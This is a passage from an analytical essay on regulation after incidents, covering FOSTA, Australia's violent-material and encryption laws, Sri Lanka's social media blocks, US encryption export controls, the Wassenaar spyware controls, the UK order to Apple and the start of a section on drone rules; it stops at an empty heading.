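*Erased* (2020), by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf for the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, is the best-known study of FOSTA's effects on sex workers. Blunt and Wolf surveyed 98 people online and questioned 38 others who worked mostly on the street. Nearly three quarters of the online group said their finances had become less stable after the law and the loss of Backpage, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Many had used online advertisements to screen clients before meeting them.

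Those numbers describe only the people who answered and don't measure how common the problems were among sex workers in general. The survey reached people through activist networks, had no comparison group, and asked respondents to judge the causes of changes in their own lives. Like GAO, it could not separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the seizure.

The economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp studied an earlier period with a stronger design, which relied on Craigslist opening its erotic services section in different American cities at different times. They estimated that the rate at which women were murdered fell by 10% to 17% after the section opened. If online advertising made sex work that much safer, closing the sites could have led to many deaths. But sex workers make up a small share of murdered women, so a fall of that size is hard to believe, and something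 else may have been changing in the same cities. It is still reasonable to think that screening a client online is safer than getting into a stranger's car, and the survey respondents' accounts fit that.

#### The courts narrow the offence

Several groups and individuals challenged FOSTA in June 2018, including a massage therapist whose lawful advertisements Craigslist had stopped accepting. A judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court in Washington, D.C. revived it in 2020 and upheld the law in July 2023, in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States*. The court upheld it by reading "promote or facilitate" to mean aiding and abetting prostitution, so the offence does not cover people who argue for legalisation or give health advice.

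That reading removed much of the vagueness, but it came five years after Craigslist closed its personals, and Craigslist did not bring them back. A ruling can protect a platform from future prosecution, but it does not give the platform much reason to reopen a feature that earned little.

FOSTA's supporters can fairly say that no platform has since held the position Backpage had. Buyers and sellers have to find each other in a particular city, so a scattered market may well be smaller, though GAO had no figures for the number of trafficking victims before and after the law. Legislators had little political reason to wait for a narrower text. They faced the same lopsided risk of blame as the officials who blocked Grok, because a trafficked girl could testify at a hearing but nobody could name the people who would lose a dating page.

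### Australia after Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours. In response, Australia's Parliament passed the *Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Act 2019* (Parliament of Australia, 2019) on 4 April, 20 days after the attack and on its last sitting day before a general election (McDonnell, 2021, *Tech Against Terrorism's Written Evidence to the Inquiry*). The Act received assent the next day.

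The Act requires services that host such material to remove it "expeditiously" and to tell the police within a reasonable time if it shows events in Australia. Individuals face up to three years in prison, according to The New Daily (2019), and companies face fines of up to 10% of annual global turnover, according to ZDNet's *eSafety thinks online platforms have done well in removing abhorrent violent content*. Parliament did not define "expeditiously", and a company that might lose a tenth of its turnover has good reason to read it as "immediately".

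The definition of the material itself is much narrower than anything in the two American laws. It covers only recordings that a perpetrator or accomplice made of terrorism involving serious harm or death, murder or attempted murder, torture, rape or violent kidnapping. Even this precise definition can leave a moderator guessing, because it depends on facts outside the recording. *Submission Parliamentary Joint Committee on Law Enforcement Inquiry* (2021), by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives the example of a video in which people drag someone from a car, punch and bind him, and bundle him into a van. The Act applies if an accomplice filmed it but not if a passer-by did. eSafety uses the example to explain a gap between its own powers, but the example also illustrates the moderator's difficulty.

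The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can notify a service that it is hosting such material. A notice is not an order to remove the material, but a company that ignores one can end up in court, where the notice helps prosecutors prove that the service was reckless. Between the law taking effect and September 2019, the Commissioner received 413 reports and sent five notices. Child sexual abuse accounted for 93% of the reports, and the Commissioner handled those under other powers.

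By October 2021 eSafety had sent 24 notices about 15 items, most of them copies of the Christchurch video. Services removed 13 of the 15. Several said the risk of prosecution was their only reason, so the Act got some footage taken down that would otherwise have stayed up. It also let eSafety act against violent extremist material on foreign servers, which its older takedown powers did not cover. After a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in October 2019, eSafety found footage of the attack on three websites that Australians could open. It sent notices to the sites and their hosts, and all of them removed the footage.

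None of the notices went to a major platform, because those companies removed material after an informal call. The regulator takes the small number of notices as evidence that the law deters. That may be true, but the number would also be small if the large companies would have cooperated without the law, and the regulator's figures can't distinguish the two explanations. The figures also can't show whether services removed lawful war footage or news reports to be safe, since nobody has to report such removals. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement from the Special Rapporteur on the right to freedom of opinion*, two United Nations experts warn that the Act raised serious concerns for free expression. Ai Group (2021), which represents employers, complained about the speed and lack of due process in this and similar laws. Floreani (2021), in *Submission*, describes a joint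 complaint by technology companies, academics and campaigners about unintended consequences. These objections are plausible, but they rest on expectations of how companies would behave, and none of the critics could point to a count of lawful posts removed.

The clearest overreach in Australia came before the Act. In the days after the attack, internet providers voluntarily blocked whole websites that carried the video or the killer's manifesto, because a provider cannot remove a single page from somebody else's site. In September 2019 the regulator formally directed providers to continue the blocking for six months. It then agreed a more careful protocol with them, which set a high threshold for any future block. The Halle footage did not meet that threshold because it had spread much less widely.

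Parliament's law enforcement committee reviewed the Act in December 2021 and recommended a forum for regular talks with industry. In May 2026 the Australian Government (2026) only noted the recommendation, saying too much time had passed for a substantive response.

By then the regulator relied mostly on a newer law, the Online Safety Act, which since January 2022 has let it order the removal of seriously harmful content wherever it is hosted. From then until December 2025 it sent 74 formal removal notices to services and their hosts over illegal or restricted content, and 3,590 informal requests, according to figures that eSafety (2026) released under freedom of information law. A service may refuse an informal request, but it has little reason to if it knows an order could follow.

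Some of the old difficulty has carried over to the new law. In 2024 X fought an order over footage of a bishop's stabbing in the Sydney suburb of Wakeley. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *What eSafety v X Corp tells us about online safety in Australia*, the dispute centred on how the footage was classified, because the regulator's powers depend on it. In October 2025 the regulator sent notices to X and Meta over footage of killings in the United States, which the official classification board had already judged illegal to show in Australia. According to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued removal notices to X and Meta* (2025), the regulator accepted blocking the footage for Australian users only.

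### Sri Lanka's nine-day block

On Easter Sunday, 21 April 2019, suicide bombers killed more than 250 people in churches and hotels in Sri Lanka. Within hours, the government blocked Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube, Instagram, Snapchat and Viber to stop false reports and further violence. It had done much the same for eight days in March 2018, after Buddhist mobs attacked Muslims around the city of Kandy. Although no vague duty was involved, the government blocked everything on the platforms, lawful or not, because judging individual posts was no easier for it than for Facebook.

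*Social media and messaging apps restored in Sri Lanka* (2019), by the internet monitoring group NetBlocks, dates the return of service to 30 April, the ninth day. News agencies listed Twitter as blocked, but the press freedom organisation CPJ, citing NetBlocks' data, reported that the site remained accessible.

Many people evaded the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. The government expected this and, according to NetBlocks' *VPN services blocked in Sri Lanka as information controls tighten* (2019), blocked one leading VPN the morning after the attacks and several more three days later. Users still had plenty of others to choose from.

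The best figures on evasion come from the earlier block, in 2018. *AfterAccess findings from Sri Lanka released in Colombo today* (2019), from the think tank LIRNEasia, reports on face-to-face interviews with 2,017 people across the country in December 2018 and January 2019. Among social media users who remembered the block, 64% said it had not affected their use, and 22% of that unaffected group had used a VPN. That is about 14% of those who remembered the block, though the true share may be higher because some of the people who were affected probably used VPNs too. Half of the unaffected group said they did not rely on social media to keep in touch with family and friends, so indifference explains much of the block's apparent failure. These estimates have a wider margin of error than the survey's overall 3.3 points, because only 37% of respondents had ever used the internet.

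The block looks even weaker when measured by activity on Facebook. Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, a researcher at the same think tank, found roughly the same level of activity during the 2018 block as in January and February, according to BuzzFeed News' *We Had To Stop Facebook*. If only about one user in seven was evading the block, activity should have fallen sharply. Perhaps the people who post the most were also the most willing to install a VPN. If so, the block mostly cut off occasional users, who are less likely than frequent posters to be spreading rumours.

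*Turning the Tap Off* (Amarasingam, 2021) summarises interviews in which every respondent had become adept at using VPNs after Sri Lanka's first social media block. Amarasingam thinks this is why the second block, in 2019, did less to interrupt the flow of information. The respondents depended on social media for their work, so they were unusually motivated and are a poor guide to the average user. Their accounts are better evidence of how the block hindered reporting. Journalists in Sri Lanka check stories by asking contacts on social media, partly because the mainstream press is close to the government, and with fewer people online they found it harder to disprove false reports.

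False reports spread despite the social media ban. People claimed that one town's water supply had been poisoned, and a fake police page on Facebook warned that officers would arrest anyone using a VPN, according to Freedom House's *Sri Lanka*. AFP's *Fake news rampant after Sri Lanka attacks despite social media ban* (2019) describes a surge in disinformation during the ban. Neither report can show how much more disinformation there would have been without the ban.

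Many Sri Lankans defended the block. In the LIRNEasia survey, 58% of social media users thought it right for the government to block social media during national unrest, and 26% disagreed. Some Sri Lankan journalists quoted in CJR's *After bombings, Sri Lanka is caught between the good and evil* (2019) said the 2019 block was justified. They had good reasons. Before the 2018 riots, a rumour spread on Facebook that police had seized 23,000 sterilisation pills from a Muslim pharmacist, and other posts called for the killing of all Muslims. Facebook was slow to act on posts in Sinhala, the majority's language. An official who had seen that, and who had to answer for hundreds of deaths, could reasonably decide that losing WhatsApp for a week was the smaller risk.

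It is unknown whether the block prevented any violence. Supporters can point out that the worst attacks on mosques and Muslim-owned shops came around 13 May, after it had ended. Critics can answer that it only postponed them, since people were still angry when the services came back. In *Shutting down social media does not reduce violence, but rather fuels it* (2019), Jan Rydzak reports that violent protest in India tended to increase during shutdowns, perhaps because peaceful protest needs more coordination than a riot does. But governments order shutdowns when they expect trouble, so some of the violence would probably have happened anyway.

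After lifting the nine-day block, the government blocked social media again on 5 May, for about ten hours, and on 13 May, for four days. In April 2022 it imposed another block, this time against protesters angry about the economy. Demand for VPNs rose by 17,000%, according to TechRadar's *Sri Lanka lifts social media ban as VPNs make it 'completely useless'*, and the government lifted the block after 16 hours.

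## Encryption and how restrictions are undone

The VPNs that helped Sri Lankans evade their government's blocks depend on *encryption*, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right *key*, a secret number, can read it. Governments restricted encryption decades before they worried about social media. They have since abandoned or narrowed many of those restrictions, usually under pressure from several sources at once.

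### Why a narrow rule is hard to write

A bank and a drug dealer can use the same encryption software, because the mathematics works on any string of numbers, whatever the numbers mean. Nobody can design a cipher that protects salary payments but fails on ransom demands. A rule can still distinguish between customers, as it did in the 1990s, when American officials let banks abroad buy stronger encryption than most other foreign buyers could.

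Encryption is also easy to copy. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked the State Department whether he could export a book on cryptography and a floppy disk containing the computer code printed in the book. The department let him export the book freely but treated the disk as a munition, even though anyone overseas who had the book could type in the code.

Governments can instead demand a way in for the police, for example through *key escrow*, in which a trusted body keeps a spare copy of every key. But anyone who steals, bribes or tricks their way to that access can use it too. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders took over wiretapping functions that an equipment maker had designed for lawful police use in a Greek mobile network, and listened to the calls of the prime minister and about a hundred other people.

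Officials can also limit how strong the encryption is. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Suppose a computer can test a billion keys a second:

| Key length | Time to try every key | American export policy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 18 minutes | Mass-market software allowed from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 2.3 years | Allowed without a licence from 1998 |
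| 64 bits | 585 years | Proposed in 1995 for products with escrowed keys |
| 128 bits | about 10²² years | Retail products freed of most controls in 2000 |

A thousand computers, each testing a billion keys per second, would break a 40-bit key in about a second. A limit on key length therefore lets anyone with enough computers break the encryption, including foreign spies, and the encryption it allows gets weaker as computers improve.

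### Cold War controls and the Clipper chip

The American encryption controls of the 1990s came from Cold War policy rather than from any incident. During the Cold War, armies and diplomats were the main users of cryptography, and Western governments coordinated their export rules to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc and China. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that officials wanted the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, which they knew they could not prevent forever, and to let them see and influence what American companies were developing.

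Two developments made the controls much more burdensome. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Then personal computers and email gave ordinary people a reason to use it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). The Justice Department investigated him for three years because copies had reached foreigners through the internet.

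Large companies such as Microsoft and Apple made a weaker version of their products for export. Smaller companies often could not afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one to everybody, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that favours strong encryption. A rule aimed at foreign governments therefore made Americans less secure.

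In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a microchip for telephones. It used a strong cipher, and the government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies so that neither could listen alone. With each call the chip sent a short block of data that let investigators with both halves of the chip's key recover the key for that conversation. Adoption was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many of the devices that other buyers might follow. Officials received 320 comments, of which two were favourable, and by March 1994 a poll found that 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

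In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's strong encryption without giving the police access. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless a block of data passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long, so a random forgery passed about once in 65,536 tries. A user could generate forgeries until one worked. Kehl and colleagues call this the "final death blow", which overstates its effect. Finding a forgery took long enough to be a nuisance before a phone call, and a criminal capable of it could have used PGP instead. The chip was also expensive, came from a single supplier and offered buyers nothing to make up for the government holding a copy of the key. The main effect of Blaze's discovery was to remove officials' last reason to persist.

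The Clinton administration then asked companies to arrange escrow themselves, with approved private agents holding the keys, and offered to relax export limits in return. Foreign governments did not support the plan. In 1997 the OECD declined to endorse it, and the European Commission rejected it, saying it would threaten privacy and trade and probably be ineffective.

A narrower American rule from the same years survived. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps but leaves users free to encrypt. After pressure from privacy groups, Congress added that a company need not decrypt what its customers encrypt, unless it supplied the encryption and can undo it.

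### What undid the export controls

The government relaxed its restrictions in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, though he still hoped to offer further relief in exchange for escrow. In September 1998 the administration freed 56-bit products and stopped requiring escrow plans in return. A year later it announced that retail products of any strength could go to most buyers, and the new rules took effect in January 2000.

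The availability of foreign encryption products probably did the most to weaken the case for the controls. Researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries by June 1999, and judged the products on average as good as American ones. The industry's other arguments depended on this foreign supply. One institute projected that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, but American companies could lose sales on that scale only if their customers could buy elsewhere. Still, evidence of foreign supply did not undo the controls by itself. The Commerce Department normally had to consider whether foreign equivalents were available before it restricted a product, but Clinton's 1996 order excluded encryption from that requirement.

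A National Research Council committee made the government's case for the controls harder to defend. Supporters of the controls had often hinted that the public would agree with them if it knew the secrets. The thirteen of the committee's sixteen members who had security clearances concluded that the debate could go ahead without classified information. The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually, starting with 56-bit products, and keeping some of them to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies. The administration did roughly this in 1998 and then went much further.

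Opponents also challenged the controls in court. The National Research Council noted that the law shielded decisions about munitions licences from judicial review, so they argued on constitutional grounds that computer code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it is censorship. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle, won before a panel of federal appeal judges in May 1999. The full court withdrew that ruling for a rehearing at the end of September, two weeks after the White House had announced its retreat, and the new rules came before the case was decided. A judge had dismissed Karn's suit in 1996, and Peter Junger, a law professor, obtained a ruling that code is speech only in April 2000, when most of the controls had gone. The courts never permanently struck down the controls, but the lawsuits created a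 risk of losing them entirely, which gave officials a reason to compromise.

The alliance between industry and civil liberties groups may explain why the government gave up escrow as well as the export limits. Companies mainly wanted to sell abroad, and privacy groups mainly wanted to keep the government from getting encryption keys. The administration offered to relax the export limits in return for escrow, which could have split the two groups, but they lobbied together. Eventually 258 House members, well over half, sponsored a bill to free exports and forbid compulsory escrow.

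Kehl and colleagues, who are campaigners themselves, give this campaign most of the credit. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, give more weight to larger changes, including the end of the Cold War and the growth of world trade in computing. They also point out that the European Union abolished its internal encryption controls in 2000 and that the United States then relaxed its own rules towards EU members. The two accounts are compatible, because the controls lasted for most of a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and people still had to press for their removal.

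The controls may have met their modest aim for a while, since officials wanted delay and got some. Even after the retreat, the Commerce Department kept limits on sales to sanctioned countries and to foreign governments and armies. But the weak encryption outlived the rule because engineers had left the old option in place, and almost nobody noticed for fifteen years. In 2015 researchers found two attacks, which they named FREAK and Logjam, that could force modern browsers and websites back onto the export-grade keys of the 1990s. By then an attacker could break those keys in hours.

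### Spyware and the Wassenaar controls

In the mid-1990s, the looser *Wassenaar Arrangement* replaced the Cold War arrangement. It is a voluntary group of countries, 41 of them by 2013, that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods. Each member enforces the lists through its own law. Unlike the encryption controls, the group's controls on hacking tools followed from real abuses. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists and researchers discovered that Western companies had sold surveillance equipment to repressive governments, and human rights organisations sued a French company over sales to Libya. Britain and France persuaded the other members to add two kinds of surveillance technology to the lists in December 2013 (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

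The more troublesome of the two was *intrusion software*. The definition covered software that avoids detection by monitoring tools or defeats a system's defences, and that also extracts data or changes how a program normally runs so that it follows outside instructions. The drafters controlled the "technology" for developing intrusion software and the products that create, deliver or operate it, such as the kits that the Italian company Hacking Team sold to police forces. They left out the software itself to avoid making a criminal of anyone whose infected laptop crossed a border.

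Much of the harm came from the word "technology". Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a web browser whose engineers work in Germany. To convince them, she writes a short program that gets past the browser's defences and makes it run her instructions. Her program fits the definition of intrusion software. She may send the program without a licence, but she needs one to send notes explaining how to build it, because they count as technology for developing intrusion software. The flaw stays open while she waits, and criminals who have found it can exploit it without seeking a licence.

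The controls had some of the intended effect at first. VUPEN, a French company that sold ways to exploit unknown software flaws, announced that it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries, according to Just Security. The EU's own control list covered intrusion software from 2015.

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft version, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It was broader than the international text required. Exports to every country except Canada would need a licence, with almost no exemptions. The draft expressly covered unpublished research on software flaws and products for *penetration testing*, in which companies attack their own networks to find weaknesses. Officials would normally refuse licences for tools that exploited previously unknown flaws, and they could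 ask applicants for source code. The bureau admitted that it did not know what impact the rule would have and asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

The department had no legal duty to ask for public comment, because the law exempts such rules, and it skipped that step when it restricted Anthropic's models in 2026. Asking for comments saved it from a serious mistake. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) describes a "deluge" of comments, many of which warned that the rule would discourage research into flaws and weaken American security. Symantec and FireEye, which sell security software, objected that the definition could cover ordinary protective products, which also hook into a system and alter how it runs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that the department's attempts to explain the rule had made it less clear.

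Some of the critics had originally wanted controls. Privacy International wrote in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the proposed language lacked strong and clear protection for research, and it urged researchers to comment. The department withdrew the draft, and in March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, said the United States would try to remove the controls from the international list.

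This proved difficult because Wassenaar changes its lists only when every member agrees. That rule should have made a bad text harder to adopt in 2013, but now it made the text harder to change. American negotiators failed in December 2016. The software industry kept up the pressure, and the trade group BSA (2017) asked Wassenaar's members to rewrite the controls so that they reached "only their intended targets". Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who would later read Amazon's report on Fable 5, advised the American delegation.

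In December 2017 the members agreed to narrower wording. The controls on software now cover products specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, where the old text had covered anything designed to operate or communicate with it. Software that installs updates with the owner's permission is exempt. So is technology that people share to report a flaw or respond to an attack, which would have spared the researcher in Texas. Hinck was still unsure whether the definition might catch legitimate tools used for other purposes. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, the American rule that eventually followed restricts exports meant for malicious activity and exports to certain countries and governments, while broadly allowing legitimate security work. The law firm also calls the rule complex, which small research teams may reasonably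 see as a burden.

The 2013 text was too broad, and the 2017 text is good evidence that a workable narrower one was available. The drafters could have found it by asking professionals who handle software flaws, but they adopted the controls without much public discussion, as Ruohonen and Kimppa note. It is less clear that even a well-drafted version restrains the spyware trade, because a licensing rule stops a sale only if the government issuing the licence wants to stop it. Hinck reports that European companies' sales to Middle Eastern rulers continued to come to light after the EU adopted the controls.

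### The police case for access and the case against

Most other disputes over encryption since 2000 have been about access for investigators. The police have a serious argument for it. A judge can authorise them to search a home, a parcel or a car, and a British government spokesperson quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) said that "the online world is no different." If only the user holds the key, even a properly granted warrant achieves nothing. When Apple began encrypting iPhones by default in 2014, the FBI's director, James Comey, said such features would "allow people to place themselves beyond the law". Long before then, the National Research Council had accepted that encryption would significantly impair some investigations and prosecutions.

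Supporters of access also dispute the claim that criminals would simply move to another service. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals wouldn't move even once an access scheme became public knowledge, as it probably would. This is plausible for the many criminals who are careless and use whatever is on their phones. It is less plausible for organised groups that already buy special equipment, and these are the groups governments usually mention.

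Security specialists reply that the comparison with a house is misleading, because a warrant opens one house, while a method of access to encrypted data has to exist for every user before anybody is suspected of anything. In 1997 a group of leading cryptographers, including Blaze and Diffie, studied the escrow proposals and concluded that escrow would make systems less secure, more expensive and harder to use. Nobody knew how to store keys for millions of people and release them quickly to thousands of police officers without ever releasing them to an impostor. The National Research Council also said that encryption prevents crimes such as the theft of trade secrets, so it is misleading to treat the question as privacy against law enforcement.

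Neither argument settles the matter. Apple already holds the keys to most data in ordinary iCloud accounts and can hand over that data under a lawful order. Many people accept this, partly because Apple can restore their photographs if they forget a password. Access to stored backups is therefore workable, and the prediction that any access must end in disaster is too strong. But Apple's arrangement exists because it suits customers, and those who want more protection can usually choose it. The harder question is whether a government may take that choice away. The answer depends heavily on how many criminals would move elsewhere and how often somebody would abuse the access, and nobody has good figures for either.

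### Demands for access after attacks

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for a worldwide ban on encryption products without a way in for governments. Public alarm was unusually high, and he could draw on proposals from the 1990s. But he dropped the idea within about a month, and the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance that October, did not restrict encryption. Investigators had found little sign that the hijackers depended on encryption. Online trade also relied on encryption by then, so a ban would have hurt banks and shops, which had learned to lobby through the alliance of the 1990s.

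The shooting in San Bernardino, California, was a closer test. On 2 December 2015 Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone but could not open it, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate used the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law on court orders, to order Apple to write software that would remove this protection. The FBI said it wanted help with a single phone. Apple refused, arguing that the software would work on other phones and that governments would ask for it again. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* says that encryption became a dinner-table topic, perhaps for the first time.

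No court settled the dispute. On 29 February a magistrate in New York ruled in a drug case that the same law could not force Apple to unlock a phone. On 28 March the government withdrew its Californian request because an outside party had found a way into Farook's phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that an FBI unit had been slow to ask outside specialists for help, and that one of them had almost finished a solution when the government went to court. This narrower measure had been within reach all along, but buying a secret flaw gives the government a reason to leave it unfixed on other people's phones.

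In April 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a draft law that would have required companies to hand over readable data, or help to produce it, whenever a court ordered them to. It covered device makers, software makers, and communications and storage providers, so none of them could have offered encryption that they were unable to undo. The White House did not support the draft, and the senators never brought it to a vote. The draft followed a vivid attack, but the FBI had already opened the phone and the technology industry opposed it almost unanimously.

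Australia's Parliament did pass an encryption law. Ministers had announced their plans in 2017 and introduced the Assistance and Access Bill in September 2018, so no single incident prompted it. But in November a man stabbed three people in Melbourne, killing one, in an attack that police treated as terrorism, and the government demanded that the bill pass before Christmas. Parliament passed it on 6 December, its last sitting day of the year, after the opposition withdrew its amendments.

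Under the Act, officials can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to give help it can already give, or order it to build a new capability to help. Companies that defy an order face fines of up to about A$10 million. Officials cannot require a company to create a "systemic weakness", roughly one that would expose people other than the target. Critics doubted that the term had a clear meaning, since a flaw in one copy of an app is usually a flaw in all of them.

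The law is still in force. In its first years, police reported using voluntary requests and no compulsory orders. Police may have held back, or companies may have cooperated because they knew an order could follow, much as platforms did with Australia's internet regulator. Either way, no company had a public order to fight, and foreign technology firms did not leave Australia. Opponents therefore had much less to organise around than their American counterparts in the 1990s, who could point to lost sales.

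### The British order to Apple

Britain's dispute with Apple did not begin with an incident either. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a *technical capability notice*, a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators. In January 2025 the government gave Apple a notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read it. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February instead of building access, much as Craigslist had closed its personals section over FOSTA.

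In its first notice, the British government sought access to the data of iCloud users anywhere in the world, according to court documents reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. This reach drew opposition from the US government. Donald Trump compared the demand to something one hears about in China, and in August 2025 his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In September the British government issued a new order, which EFF (2025), citing the Financial Times, described as limited to British users. American pressure thus seems to have removed only the order's foreign reach. EFF considers the new order no better than the first, and for British users that is correct.

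Secrecy has made the order unusually hard to oppose. The government wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal refused in April 2025. The tribunal later dismissed the claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Two members of the US Congress complained to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple discuss the matter with the American vice president and attorney general but not with Congress.

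On 19 November 2026 three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), officially confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that confirmation would damage national security. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an account by the privacy community anoni.net, the judges inferred that newspaper reports citing official sources came from authorised briefings, so confirmation would tell Britain's enemies little new. As Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) stresses, the judges ruled only on whether the notice's existence could be confirmed. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret.

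On 21 November new users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users could still use it, but Apple has said they will eventually have to switch it off to keep their accounts. Someone determined to hide files can encrypt them before uploading them or use another service, so the people most likely to lose the protection are those who relied on Apple to provide it. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple will argue that the Act does not allow the government to control the security features a company offers, and that the order interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires.

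## Drones and the move from bans to graded rules

Officials can separate risky uses from harmless ones more easily with drones than with encryption, because a drone's weight and position affect how much harm it can do. At the same speed, a 25-kilogram drone hits with 100 times the energy of a 250-gram one, and either is more dangerous beside a runway than over a field. A regulator can therefore write a *graded rule*, with light requirements for flying a small drone in open country and much stricter ones for flying a heavy drone near an airport.

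Four countries have moved towards such rules by different routes:

| | Trigger | First response | Time to revision | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Sightings by pilots and a crash at the White House, 2015 | Registration for nearly every hobbyist, December 2015 | Struck down after 17 months, restored within seven more | In force, with a test and remote identification added |
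| India | Growing civilian interest; no particular incident | Ban on all non-government flights, October 2014 | Four years to a permit system, nearly seven to a workable one | Liberal rules of August 2021 |
| United Kingdom | Closure of Gatwick airport, December 2018 | Wider no-fly zones around airports, March 2019 | Never narrowed | In force, with registration and remote identification added |
| Denmark | Sightings at airports and military bases, September 2025 | Ban on all civilian flights | Five days | Expired; stricter identification rules drafted |

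### What a graded rule depends on

A ban needs very little preparation. Denmark's ban had six short sections, whereas the graded rules its officials drafted the next year run to 38 pages. To enforce rules like these, officials need a register of drone owners, a map of permitted zones, a licensing system to ensure pilots are competent, and *remote identification*, a radio signal that a drone sends to identify itself as it flies.

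These tools depend on one another. Police can use the registration number in a drone's signal only if they can look it up. Without the signal, the register helps only after somebody recovers the drone, because nobody can read a label on a small aircraft 100 metres up. Zones are unfair to pilots who have no reliable map of them.

The Danish Transport Agency's *Ordinance supplementing Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* is a good example of how finely a regulator can grade a rule once the tools exist. Under this draft, nobody may fly within 8 km of a runway at an airport that aircraft can use in poor visibility, unless the pilot has a certificate of competence. Certified pilots may come closer if they stay low:

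| Distance from the runway | Maximum height with a certificate |
|---|---|
| 6–8 km | 120 m (100 m on approach and departure paths) |
| 3–6 km | 40 m |
| 2–3 km | 30 m |
| Under 2 km | No flight without an individual exemption |

The agency may also grant exemptions for flights in the public interest, for research or for business, but a business must show that the job needs a drone. Hobbyists with drones under 250 grams don't have to keep a flight log, and 12-year-olds may fly these drones, but pilots of heavier ones must be at least 15. A surveyor with a certificate could therefore photograph a church roof 4 km from a runway, which a ban would have prevented.

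### The American register

On 26 January 2015 a small drone crashed in the grounds of the White House. The pilot, an off-duty government employee flying for fun, came forward the same day. The accident hurt nobody, but it alarmed people because radar had not detected the drone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited the crash in December, when it required hobbyists to register their drones, but it relied more on the rise in reports of potentially unsafe flights. According to its *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015), the FAA received 238 such reports in 2014 and 1,133 in 2015 by early December.

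Most of that rise probably came from growth in the number of drones. The FAA estimated that hobbyists flew 200,000 small drones in 2014 and that people would buy another 1.6 million in 2015, half of them in the last three months of the year. That implies about a million in use by the autumn, or roughly 1.2 reports per thousand drones in 2014 and 1.1 in 2015. The FAA also wrote that reports had "escalated at an increasing rate" over several months, but in its own table they peak at 193 in August and fall to 96 in November. The November count may have been incomplete, and fewer people fly in cold weather.

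More drones still meant more danger in total, and some of the harm was serious. In June 2015, drones over a Californian wildfire grounded four firefighting aircraft for two and a half hours. The next month, another drone delayed aircraft by 20 minutes at a fire that officers thought they could otherwise have stopped at under 100 acres. Registration would have done little in either case, because a register cannot identify a drone that flies away. The FAA's stronger argument for registration was education. It expected 800,000 new drones before the end of the year, many of them owned by people who knew nothing about airspace, and registration gave it a chance to teach them the rules before their first flight.

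This was also why the FAA hurried. It had asked for information in October and convened a task force, but it skipped the usual public comment on the rule itself, which took effect on 21 December. Anyone flying a drone weighing between 250 grams and 25 kilograms outdoors had to give a name, address and email, pay a single $5 fee for all their drones and mark each one with a number. The rule was mild but blunt, since it covered almost every hobbyist in the country.

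#### Why the court struck it down

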